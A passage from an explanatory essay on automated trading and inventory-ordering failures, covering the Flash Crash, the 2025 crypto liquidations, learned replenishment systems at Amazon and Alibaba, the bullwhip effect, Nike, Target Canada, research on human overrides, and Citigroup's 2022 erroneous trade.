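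Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, many of which came from ordinary customers whose stop-loss orders (instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level) had taken effect automatically. By 3:08 most prices were close to their levels before the collapse.

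### The dispute over causes

According to the joint report, the large sale set off the crash and the fast firms' trading made it worse. Part of its evidence that the program's design mattered is an earlier sale of a similar number of contracts by the same company. For that sale, the company combined manual trading with several programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

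Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported some traders' doubts under a headline suggesting that the hot potato was a red herring. Interpretations of the evidence differed even within the CFTC. Commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and pointed to the nervous market and the shortage of buyers before the sale began.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested whether fast firms had behaved unusually. They obtained records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with codes identifying the buyer's and seller's accounts. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then measured how each group's holdings changed, second by second, as the price moved.

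While prices collapsed, the high-frequency traders followed much the same pattern as on the previous days, but the market makers changed theirs. Neither group was able or willing to take on nearly as much as was for sale. The high-frequency traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. As prices fell, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of the difference went to traders who could hold larger positions, some of whom were probably selling shares at the same time.

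This result fits the Avellaneda–Stoikov rule, in which a market maker's willingness to buy falls as its holdings grow. A firm protects itself by keeping its holdings small, as its owners want. But the result doesn't show that the fast firms were blameless. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further as they sold. They also routinely sell just before the price falls. On the three earlier days, they made 34 percent of the sales that used up existing offers to buy, but 55 percent of those sales in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step.

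This habit costs slower traders a tiny amount each time in a calm market, but it could speed up a collapse when there are few buyers, even though the fast firms are doing nothing new. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the published version, they make the narrower claim that these traders' trading pattern did not change.

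The paper and the joint report also shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. Part of the joint report's account was based on an early version of the paper, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the mutual-fund company's program only placed offers and waited for buyers, and never sent orders that would trade immediately. If so, the program could hardly have been dumping contracts at any price. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. They argue that the link between the E-mini and the stock market may have broken down. When traders stop buying futures and selling the matching shares, a seller of futures can no longer reach the much larger group of share buyers, and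 the price has to fall further to attract a buyer.

### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the Justice Department and the CFTC offered a further explanation. They charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge how much is for sale. For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply might place large offers to sell, wait for others to react and the price to drop, buy, and then cancel the offers.

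Sarao used software to do this in the E-mini. It placed several large sell orders just above the current price and moved them with it, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. According to the authorities, he ran it for more than two hours on 6 May. His orders were worth up to about $200 million and at times made up 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders in the book. The software changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

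Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but it does not establish that he caused the crash. It is plausible that he contributed, because programs that analyzed the order book would have detected far more selling than there really was, and their owners may have become less willing to buy. The CFTC said his orders had contributed to an imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash, which is a weaker claim than many headlines suggested.

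Sarao switched the software off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, which counts against a larger role for him. He also used similar methods on many other days when the market did not crash. Meanwhile, the mutual-fund company's program was selling real contracts, which somebody had to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues can't settle the question because their data covered completed trades but not cancelled orders, which are the evidence a spoofer leaves.

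Sarao was probably a contributor at most. The strongest explanation is still that a program which treated trading volume as a sign of demand sold a large amount in a nervous market, and the firms that bought from it would not hold what they bought. It is still uncertain how much each of these factors mattered. Sarao's software broke rules but worked as he intended. None of the other programs needed to break a rule or contain an error for the crash to happen.

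### Forced sales in October 2025

The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 is a more recent example, in which the exchanges' own rules included automatic selling. Crypto exchanges let traders borrow to take positions several times larger than their deposits. Suppose a trader deposits $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 of a coin. If the price falls by 5 percent, only $5 of her own money is left. If that is the exchange's minimum, its software liquidates her position, meaning it sells her coins at once so that the loan can be repaid.

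Her coins add to the supply and push the price down. A second trader, who deposited $12 and borrowed $88, reaches the same minimum when the fall reaches 7 percent, and the software sells his coins too. Each sale follows the rules, but together the sales can push the price far below where it would have gone if the owners had been free to wait. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* points out that exchanges can sell owners' coins before the owners can react, and that frozen exchange interfaces kept some traders from managing their positions or moving money.

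Prices fell that day after Donald Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* puts the start of the chain reaction at 20:50 UTC (4:50 p.m. in New York). Exchanges liquidated $6.93 billion of positions in the next 40 minutes, including $3.21 billion in a single minute. Bitcoin fell more than 14 percent from that day's high, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. ATOM, a smaller coin, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance, much as Accenture's shares had fallen to a cent in 2010.

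Some exchanges also used automatic deleveraging, which closes other traders' profitable positions when a losing trader's deposit doesn't cover the loss. This can hurt cautious traders. If someone had balanced a bet on rising prices with a bet on falling ones, the exchange could close the second bet just when its gains were covering losses on the first.

The size of the event is uncertain. Amberdata counted $9.89 billion of liquidations over about 14 hours, but most other sources give around $19 billion over 24 hours. Much of the gap probably comes from which exchanges each count includes, since CryptoSlate's *Weekend 'Crypto Black Friday' liquidation cascade* attributes more than $10 billion to the exchange Hyperliquid alone. These totals normally measure the size of the positions that exchanges closed, not the money that traders lost. In the example above, liquidating $95 of coins costs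 the trader about $5. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, from the law firm SKrypto, describes $19.3 billion as value destroyed, which is probably a large overstatement. It also reports that exchanges liquidated at least 1.6 million accounts.

The cause is in dispute here too. Loke reports in *What Is October 10th?* that, months later, the chief executive of the exchange OKX blamed marketing campaigns by its competitor Binance for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe. Others blame excessive borrowing, a deliberate attack or the absence of rules for market makers. The published figures come mostly from data vendors and firms in the industry, so the evidence is weaker than for Knight or the Flash Crash, where investigators could examine individual firms' records. The forced sales are not in dispute, and they are enough to explain why falling prices led to further falls, whatever made the crash so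 severe.

### How fast people responded

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Flash Crash, 2010 | Crypto liquidations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest sign | E-mails about 90 minutes before the market opened | A falling market, then a large sale from 2:32 | Falling prices after the tariff announcement |
| Speed | About $150 million of unwanted positions a minute, on average | A further 5–6 percent off share indices in about four and a half minutes | $3.21 billion of forced sales in the fastest minute |
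| What stopped it | Staff stopped the orders after about 45 minutes | An automatic pause in the E-mini, 13 minutes after the sale began; individual shares took longer | Forced sales slowed after about 40 minutes |
| Time until an explanation | SEC order after 14 months | Official report after nearly five months | Cause still in dispute months later |

Regulators published a preliminary report on the Flash Crash only twelve days after it happened, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). That was still far too late to help anyone trading at the time. A full diagnosis can prevent the next failure, but the people watching a market have to decide whether to stop a program long before that diagnosis is available.

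Senior staff at Knight saw the positions at the opening, but most of the 45 minutes went on trying to find the cause while the firm kept trading. In the Flash Crash, better monitoring at each firm might not have helped much. A supervisor at a high-frequency firm could have seen that the firm's holdings were as small as usual and correctly concluded that the program was working. The exchange was better placed to detect the danger because it had the whole order book for the E-mini, but even there the response was triggered by a rule rather than a person. In October 2025, a trader watching his account the whole time could still have found that he could neither add money nor sell.

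Automatic responses were fast enough in both the Flash Crash and October 2025, but not all of them helped the market. The five-second pause applied to the whole E-mini market and gave buyers time to return. The trading firms' automatic stops in 2010 and the crypto exchanges' forced sales in 2025 also worked as designed, but they protected the firms and exchanges by removing buyers or adding sellers when buyers were scarce.

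A quick human response would still have greatly reduced Knight's loss. If somebody had noticed the positions and disconnected the router within two minutes of the opening, Knight would have accumulated about $300 million of unwanted positions at the average rate, 150 times the holding account's limit. If it had lost the same share of their value, the loss would have been about $20 million instead of $460 million.

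## How automated ordering works and how its errors grow

When an ordering program goes wrong, the damage happens over weeks or months, so people have far longer to notice than Knight's staff had. But the first visible sign may be an empty shelf or a full warehouse, and by then the retailer has often committed to buying more of the wrong goods.

### From a forecast to a purchase order

The oat-milk rule described earlier waits until stock falls to a set level. Many systems instead top up the stock at regular intervals. For each product, the software forecasts demand over the period that the order has to cover and adds a reserve, which gives a target stock level. It then subtracts what the retailer already has:

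order = target − stock on hand − stock on order

The software subtracts the stock on the shelf and the stock already on its way from the target, and orders the difference. If the difference is negative, it orders nothing. For example, with a target of 50 cartons, 22 on the shelf and 20 on a lorry, it orders 8. A program that didn't count the cartons on the lorry would order 28, and could repeat the mistake every day until the lorry arrived.

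### How much to stock

To set the target, somebody has to decide how bad it is to run out compared with having too much. Suppose a shop buys a product for £6, sells it for £10 and clears any leftovers at the end of the week for £4 each. Each missed sale costs £4 in lost profit, and each leftover costs £2. Weekly demand follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

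If the shop stocks 100, there is an even chance that one more unit would sell. That unit has an expected gain of £2 (half of £4) and an expected loss of £1 (half of £2), so the shop should buy it. Each further unit is less likely to sell. The gain and the loss balance when the chance that the stock covers the whole week's demand equals

shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost) = 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 2/3

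Two thirds of the time, normally distributed demand is less than 0.43 standard deviations above its average. The shop should therefore stock 100 + 0.43 × 20, or about 109. This is called the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy.

The costs are partly a matter of judgement. A manager who thinks disappointed customers may never come back might put the cost of a shortage at £18. The ratio then rises to 0.9 and the target to 126, though the forecast is unchanged. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, says both costs are difficult to measure in practice. Alibaba instead looks at how often a product runs out and how many days the average item sits in the warehouse. In one test, it treated a fall of one percentage point in the first measure as worth about two days in the second.

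Demand is also hard to measure, because sales stop when the stock runs out. After a shortage, a program that treats sales as demand will forecast too little, order too little and sell out again, so its next sales figure will also understate demand. Online retailers can partly correct for this because they know how many people viewed a product. If 5 percent of visitors normally buy it and 400 people view the page while it is out of stock, the software adds 20 missed sales to the record.

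### Ordering systems that learn

Under the newsvendor rule, one program predicts demand and a formula turns the prediction into an order. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon's researchers trained a single neural network to do both. The network takes in a product's current stock, orders on their way, past demand, page views, price, cost, brand and description, as well as the dates of public holidays. It outputs the quantity to order.

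The researchers trained the network by replaying two years of history. In each simulated week, the network places an order, and the simulator delivers it after a delay, sells as much as demand and stock allow, and adds up the money earned and spent. Each step is simple arithmetic, so the software can calculate how a small change to any of the network's internal numbers would have changed the total profit. It then adjusts all those numbers slightly to increase the profit, and repeats this many times with data from thousands of products.

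This method assumes that demand, prices and delivery times would have been the same whatever Amazon had ordered. This assumption is less reliable for a customer large enough to use up a supplier's stock. The simulator also assumed that suppliers always ship the full amount.

The researchers tested the network on 19 later weeks. It earned 79 percent as much as an imaginary buyer who knew the future, compared with 65 percent for the newsvendor rule. When they scaled the newsvendor rule to a typical delivery time, it earned 74 percent, so this simple correction achieved nearly two thirds of the network's improvement.

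Amazon then randomly assigned 10,000 products either to the network or to its existing newsvendor system for 26 weeks. Stock was about 12 percent lower under the network, plus or minus 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. This is the strongest evidence for learned ordering because the trial was randomized and used real products. But Madeka and colleagues don't report how large a revenue loss could have gone undetected.

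Amazon's network set order quantities directly because topping up to a target isn't the best possible rule when delivery times vary and customers won't wait. Alibaba's later network outputs a target stock level instead, and ordinary code subtracts the stock on hand and on order to get the order quantity. More code ties the target to past and forecast demand. The network could in principle learn to cancel out both steps, but they make obvious mistakes less likely, such as a large order for a product that already fills the warehouse. In Alibaba's tests on past data, the same training method without these additions raised the share of days that products were out of stock by 10 percentage points, even though it held about six more days' worth of stock.

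Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon also built known features of good ordering rules into a neural network, in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025). Earlier results help explain why both companies did this. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), learned systems had matched good traditional rules on some standard problems only after extensive tuning, and specialised rules often outperformed the learned systems.

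Since October 2025, Alibaba's network has made all replenishment decisions for the more than 100,000 products that the company itself sells on Tmall, its shopping platform. The network sets orders separately for about 20 main warehouses, and Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data.

The evidence that it works better than Alibaba's older systems is weaker than Amazon's. In a 2024 pilot, the average item spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse, relative to products outside the pilot, and products ran out slightly less often. But Alibaba had chosen products with serious stock problems, and such products often improve anyway. When it extended the network to most products in April 2025, imported items spent one day less in the warehouse and domestic items two days less, with no noticeable change in how often they ran out. For this comparison, Alibaba had to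 simulate what its old systems would have done.

*ORPR* (2025) reports that JD.com, another Chinese retailer, ran a 30-day live trial in September 2025 and had a learned system managing 331 products by October. The researchers left lost sales out of the results because they could not tell what customers would have bought. Any retailer can reduce its stock by ordering less, so a trial that doesn't count lost sales can't show whether the reduction was worthwhile.

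### Small changes become large ones

Suppliers' software uses a retailer's orders to forecast demand. Managers at Procter & Gamble found that shop sales of Pampers nappies varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) use this example to introduce the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shop to wholesaler to manufacturer.

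Suppose customers normally buy 1,000 packs of nappies a week. The shop, the wholesaler and the manufacturer each wait two weeks for deliveries, so each sets its target at two weeks of demand. Each forecasts weekly demand by averaging the last four weeks. One week, customers buy 1,200 packs.

The shop has to replace the 1,200 packs it sold. Its four-week average also rises from 1,000 to 1,050, which raises its target from 2,000 to 2,100, so it orders 1,300. Four weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average. The target falls back to 2,000 and the shop orders only 900. The wholesaler makes the same calculation from the shop's orders, and the manufacturer makes it from the wholesaler's. In the weeks missing from this table, everyone orders 1,000.

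| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Manufacturer orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,450 | 1,675 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 325 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,225 |
| 13 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 975 |

After customers bought 200 extra packs just once, the manufacturer's orders for materials rose by two thirds and then fell by two thirds. None of the three programs contains an error, but each treats a larger order as a sign that demand has risen. The mutual-fund company's program in the Flash Crash treated trading volume in much the same way.

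Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated the least amplification that this kind of forecasting can produce. If a firm waits L periods for a delivery and averages demand over the last p periods, the variance of its orders is at least

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of the demand it receives. With L = 2 and p = 4, this is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The shop in the table matches this minimum exactly. Customer demand was 200 above normal once, while the shop's orders were 300 above normal once and 100 below it once, and (300² + 100²) ÷ 200² = 2.5.

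Over three firms, the minimum growth is 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 15.6. The growth in the table is larger, about 24, because each firm cuts its order in the same week that its earlier large order drops out of the next firm's average.

If all three firms could see what customers were buying, they could base their forecasts on those purchases instead of on one another's orders. The formula then uses their combined delivery time of six weeks, which gives a minimum of 1 + 3 + 4.5 = 8.5. In terms of standard deviations, the manufacturer's orders would vary at least 2.9 times as widely as customer demand, instead of about four times. Sharing data removes only part of the problem because each firm still has to order ahead of delivery.

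Faster deliveries also help. If each delivery took one week instead of two, the minimum for a single firm would fall from 2.5 to about 1.6. With two-week deliveries, averaging twelve weeks of demand instead of four would reduce it to about 1.4, but the software would then respond more slowly to a lasting change in demand. A learned system might recognise a one-week peak and pass on less of it. But the published results of the Amazon and Alibaba trials cover the retailers' own stock and sales, and don't show whether suppliers received steadier orders.

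The bullwhip effect has other causes. Lee and colleagues point to firms that save up their orders and send them together. If a wholesaler's customers all run their planning software at the end of the month, for example, the wholesaler receives a month's orders at once. Promotions lead customers to stockpile and then stop buying. If a supplier shares out goods in proportion to orders during a shortage, its customers have a reason to order more than they need, and the supplier may mistake these inflated orders for real demand.

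### Nike's unwanted shoes

In early 2001 Nike had 5 million pairs of shoes that no retailer had ordered and too few of popular models such as the Air Force One (Los Angeles Times, *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*). Nike blamed new planning software from i2 Technologies and said the problems would cut its quarterly shoe sales by $80 million to $100 million. Its shares fell 19 percent and i2's fell 22 percent (Los Angeles Times, *I2 Shares Plunge After Complaint on Product*, 2001).

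Nike (2001) reported a quarterly profit of $97 million, down from $145 million a year earlier, and blamed both the new software system and weak American footwear sales. It did not say how much each contributed.

CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, a later account in a technology-management magazine, reports that staff had to move data by hand, as often as once a week, between the i2 program that forecast demand and the one that planned supply. It is disputed whether i2's product or Nike's installation of it was at fault. i2 blamed Nike's customised installation, while analysts quoted by the *Los Angeles Times* put more weight on haste and complexity, which were management decisions.

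Nike may also have bought the wrong kind of software. It asks retailers to commit to orders far in advance, so it had less need than most companies to predict demand from past sales. CIO magazine considers this choice of software the project's main strategic mistake. In spring 2001 Nike stopped using i2's forecasting program for short- and medium-term planning of sneaker production.

Nike says it had fixed the technical problems by November 2000, about three months before it warned investors. Correcting the software did not get rid of the surplus shoes or fill the gaps in supply, so the earlier errors continued to affect sales.

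### Target Canada's product data

The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013. In January 2015 its Canadian business filed for protection from creditors, and then closed all 133 stores. The most detailed account is Castaldo's magazine article *The Last Days of Target*, which is based on interviews with nearly 30 former employees. They spoke anonymously and Target would not discuss specific problems, so many details depend on the employees' memories. Fortune (2015) also reports supply-chain problems and empty shelves, but adds that the stores were in poor locations and charged high prices.

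Target's software relied on records for about 75,000 products, each with dozens of entries, such as the product's dimensions and how many came in a case. Young employees with little training had to collect this information from suppliers in a hurry. Some records used inches instead of centimetres, while others swapped width and length or used the wrong currency. An internal team estimated that about 30 percent of the information was accurate, compared with 98 to 99 percent in Target's American system.

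One wrong entry could hold up a delivery. If the records listed 1,000 toothbrushes as ten boxes of 100 and they arrived as four boxes of 250, the warehouse software could not match them to an order, and workers had to put the boxes aside. The warehouse software also had trouble exchanging data with the main database, which was a technical fault rather than a data-entry error.

Target had ordered far more than it could sell, so its warehouses were overflowing even though many shelves were empty. Its forecasting software needed years of sales history, which new stores didn't have, so buyers used projections from the American head office. Those projections treated the Canadian stores as if they were established. The software would have ordered too much even with perfect product data, because the sales forecasts managers had chosen to use were wrong.

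Another program was supposed to alert staff when shelves needed refilling, but it relied on the exact dimensions of every product and shelf. It worked so badly in the first three stores that Target Canada's president switched it off for several months, and employees had to check the shelves by eye.

Head office often didn't know which products had run out. Target judged its analysts by the percentage of their products that were in stock. Some analysts found that if they turned off automatic replenishment for a product, the software no longer reported it as out of stock. Their figures improved, but the warehouse received no request to send more. People involved in the discovery told Castaldo that some analysts may have turned the function off by mistake. When a new president ordered it back on in 2014, managers saw for the first time how few products were really in stock.

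Target had time to react before this failure. Staff found the data errors in 2012 and spent two weeks that autumn checking records by hand. A month before the first stores opened, two senior employees warned that shelves might be empty, but neither openly proposed a delay. Target had paid $1.8 billion for the leases and would owe rent on any store it left closed. It opened 124 stores in 2013 without first fixing the underlying problems.

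In 2014 Target Canada finally installed software that checked entries, as its American system already did. If a product's barcode number was a digit short, for instance, the order could not go ahead until someone corrected it. The stores were much better stocked by the end of that year. When Target's new chief executive toured some of them in January 2015, the shelves were full but there were few customers.

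## What people do when asked to watch or override

Ordering software usually leaves people hours or days to check its decisions, and many retailers keep buyers who can override it by changing an order it has proposed or placed. Amazon spent several years discouraging its buyers from doing so.

### Amazon's "hands off the wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers decided how much of each product to buy, agreed prices with suppliers and placed the orders. In 2012 the company's executives began to ask whether software could do this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*. Textbook machine-learning methods worked for up to about 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. Its researchers tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and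 comparing the results with the actual figures.

Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them as advice in the vendor managers' ordering tools. In 2015 it named the project "Hands off the Wheel" and began letting the software act on its own forecasts. Senior executives set targets for the share of retail staff's actions that should be fully automated.

At first, Amazon's managers could easily override its ordering software, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report that appeared in the Los Angeles Times. If a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, for example, a manager could increase the order to meet demand the software could not predict. Amazon later discouraged such changes and made managers justify them. Kantrowitz adds that some changes needed approval from a category manager, a senior executive.

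Both accounts rest largely on former employees and unnamed sources. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, appears in both. She told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model" and told Kantrowitz that buyers had lost much of their freedom to order. Neither account compares the profit on orders that managers changed with the profit on those they left alone. Amazon's randomized trial compared its neural network with an older automatic system, not with buyers, so it doesn't provide this comparison either.

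*Against Your Better Judgment?*, which combines a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, recommends that companies limit changes to statistical forecasts, require managers to justify them in writing and check afterwards whether they helped. But at Amazon, the push to automate also made managers reluctant to step in, according to Bloomberg's sources. A later fall in overrides could therefore mean either that the software had improved or that managers no longer thought corrections were worth the effort.

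### When overriding the software pays

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied another retailer, a supermarket chain whose software suggested orders that store managers could change. Their data covered 19,417 product-store combinations across five stores. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

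The software's calculation left out the cost of unpacking and shelving goods, which matters when several large deliveries come on the same day, and the extra sales that a fuller shelf can bring. By that calculation, the managers' changes would have looked like errors, because they brought goods in before the shop needed them. Van Donselaar and colleagues' analysis suggests that the managers improved on the system by taking both the handling costs and the extra sales into account. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. The overrides were therefore most useful as evidence of what the software's objective had left out. Once the researchers had added this to the calculation, the managers no longer needed to make the same correction every week.

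Merchants at a car-parts retailer did less well when they overrode a data-driven tool. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha report that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining products. A new part has little sales history for software to learn from, and a merchant may have heard from the supplier how well it is likely to sell. Merchants have less to add once a part has years of sales history. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that the retailer's merchants could choose which products to stock and let the algorithm divide them among the stores.

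A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared full automation with a system in which merchants could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to set stock. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92 percent on average. The results may differ because these merchants supplied what they knew about demand and left the rest of the calculation to the software. But nobody has tested the two kinds of override side by side, and the experiments may differ in other ways.

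The 2025 experiment covered 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers. Its web appendix, by Kesavan and colleagues, divides the products into ten equal groups by the gross margin they had earned the year before. The top two groups provided about 97 percent of the net gain. In three of the lower groups, the merchants' changes reduced profit, though the evidence for one of these is weak. Merchants had more reason to think carefully about the products that earned the most, but among established products they changed the forecast about as often for low earners (79 percent of products) as for high earners (82 percent).

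### Why a well-informed change can still do harm

A person who knows something the software doesn't can still make its forecasts worse. Suppose the software's forecast is always either 10 units too high or 10 units too low, and a merchant changes every forecast by 10. The error disappears if she picks the right direction and grows to 20 if she picks the wrong one. Forecasters often judge accuracy by squaring each error, which makes large errors count for more. The squared error is 100 if she does nothing, 0 if she is right and 400 if she is wrong. On this measure, she has to be right three quarters of the time to do as well as the software.

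The general rule follows from the formula for the variance of a sum:

variance of the new error = variance of the software's error + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of the two

The covariance is negative when people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. If the changes have no overall bias, they improve accuracy only when the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than half the variance they add. The merchants' changes in the 2025 experiment met this condition. They added about 2,361 to the variance but removed about 4,130 by offsetting the software's errors, a net reduction of about 1,768.

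Many forecasters do less well. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, co-written by Goodwin and De Baets, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's changes improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes usually helped, especially large ones. An earlier study of four companies by Fildes and others found that small changes tended to reduce accuracy and large ones to improve it. This makes sense if people make large changes when they have real news, such as a lost customer, and small ones because they feel they ought to do something.

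Kesavan and colleagues found that better forecasts need not bring better profits. A retailer can lose more from a slightly wrong forecast for its best seller than from a bad forecast for a cheap part that sells twice a year. A company that checks its overrides only for accuracy may therefore keep the wrong ones.

### Approving each order or giving occasional guidance

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested how much power a reviewer should have. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played an ordering game with real demand data. Each person played one round under each of three arrangements, in random order. A standard stocking formula produced a suggested order. In some rounds, a large language model then used this suggestion, the product's description and the calendar to propose its own order, with reasons. The table gives average scores, with higher scores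 meaning more profit.

| Who placed the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| Language model alone | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the language model's suggestion and reasons | 0.534 |

People who made each decision themselves scored about 11 percent higher than the language model did alone, but people who could only give it occasional guidance did not improve on its score. One reason for the difference is that some deliveries never arrived. The model could fail to detect this and continue as if the goods were on their way, whereas a person about to place an order could step in.

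Baek and colleagues calculated that at least 30 to 60 percent of players, depending on the product, must have done better than either they or the software would have done alone. The average therefore can't be explained only by weak players copying the software and strong ones ignoring it. Their result is unusual, since they cite a review of many experiments, by Vaccaro and others, which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone.

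Conditions in the game favoured human judgment. Each player looked after one product at a time and had nothing else to do. Players also saw the full demand even when they had run out of stock, which real shops can't observe. The result supports giving a person the final decision on a few orders she has time to consider, but it doesn't show that she would help with thousands.

### Trusting software too much or too little

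One well-known reason review often disappoints is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that told them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong action. The gauges were always correct, and everyone could read them.

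Students without the aid did better overall. Those who had it missed events that it failed to announce, and some followed its advice even when the gauges showed it was wrong. The aid was supposed to be an extra check, but many students relied on it instead of checking for themselves.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject software after seeing it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as predicting from applications how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. They forgave a person's errors more easily than a model's, and those who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

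The same office can trust software too much and too little. A buyer may approve suggested orders for months without reading them, then distrust all of them after one obvious mistake, such as a pallet of sun cream ordered in November. A remedy for one habit can also worsen the other. Showing buyers the software's past mistakes may make them more alert, but it may also put them off good advice. Requiring buyers to justify every change discourages needless changes, but it also makes accepting a wrong order easier than correcting it.

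Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing adjustments may help a company persuade its staff to accept new software, but the finding doesn't show that the adjustments are any good.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to help protect the bank against losses on a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order screen had one box for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

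The trader then checked the size of the sale in one field on the screen. This field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was not working that morning and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

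A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings. It showed 18 lines at a time, so a trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read them all. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reports that 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were for soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The most useful soft block was for a sale worth more than $100 million, but without the price feed its warning showed only that the software could not find the total value.

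The window offered one button to cancel everything and another to override the soft warnings. The trader chose the override without scrolling down. A last window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A sale of $58 million spread over 349 companies averages about $166,000 each, far below the $50 million that set off a warning for a single order, so the length of the list alone was a sign that something was badly wrong.

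| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered them by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold the shares before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended orders worth about 94 percent of the total. The bank's trading algorithm also split the rest into small orders to sell over the day, which kept most of it out of the market. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

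The people on the loop, who monitored the orders, did no better than the trader in the loop. The desk that normally watched such orders had handed its work to another team because of staff leave. That team did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the team phoned other desks and read the news to find out why, and did not at first connect the fall to their own bank. A separate monitoring team had software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This second team e-mailed the covering team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

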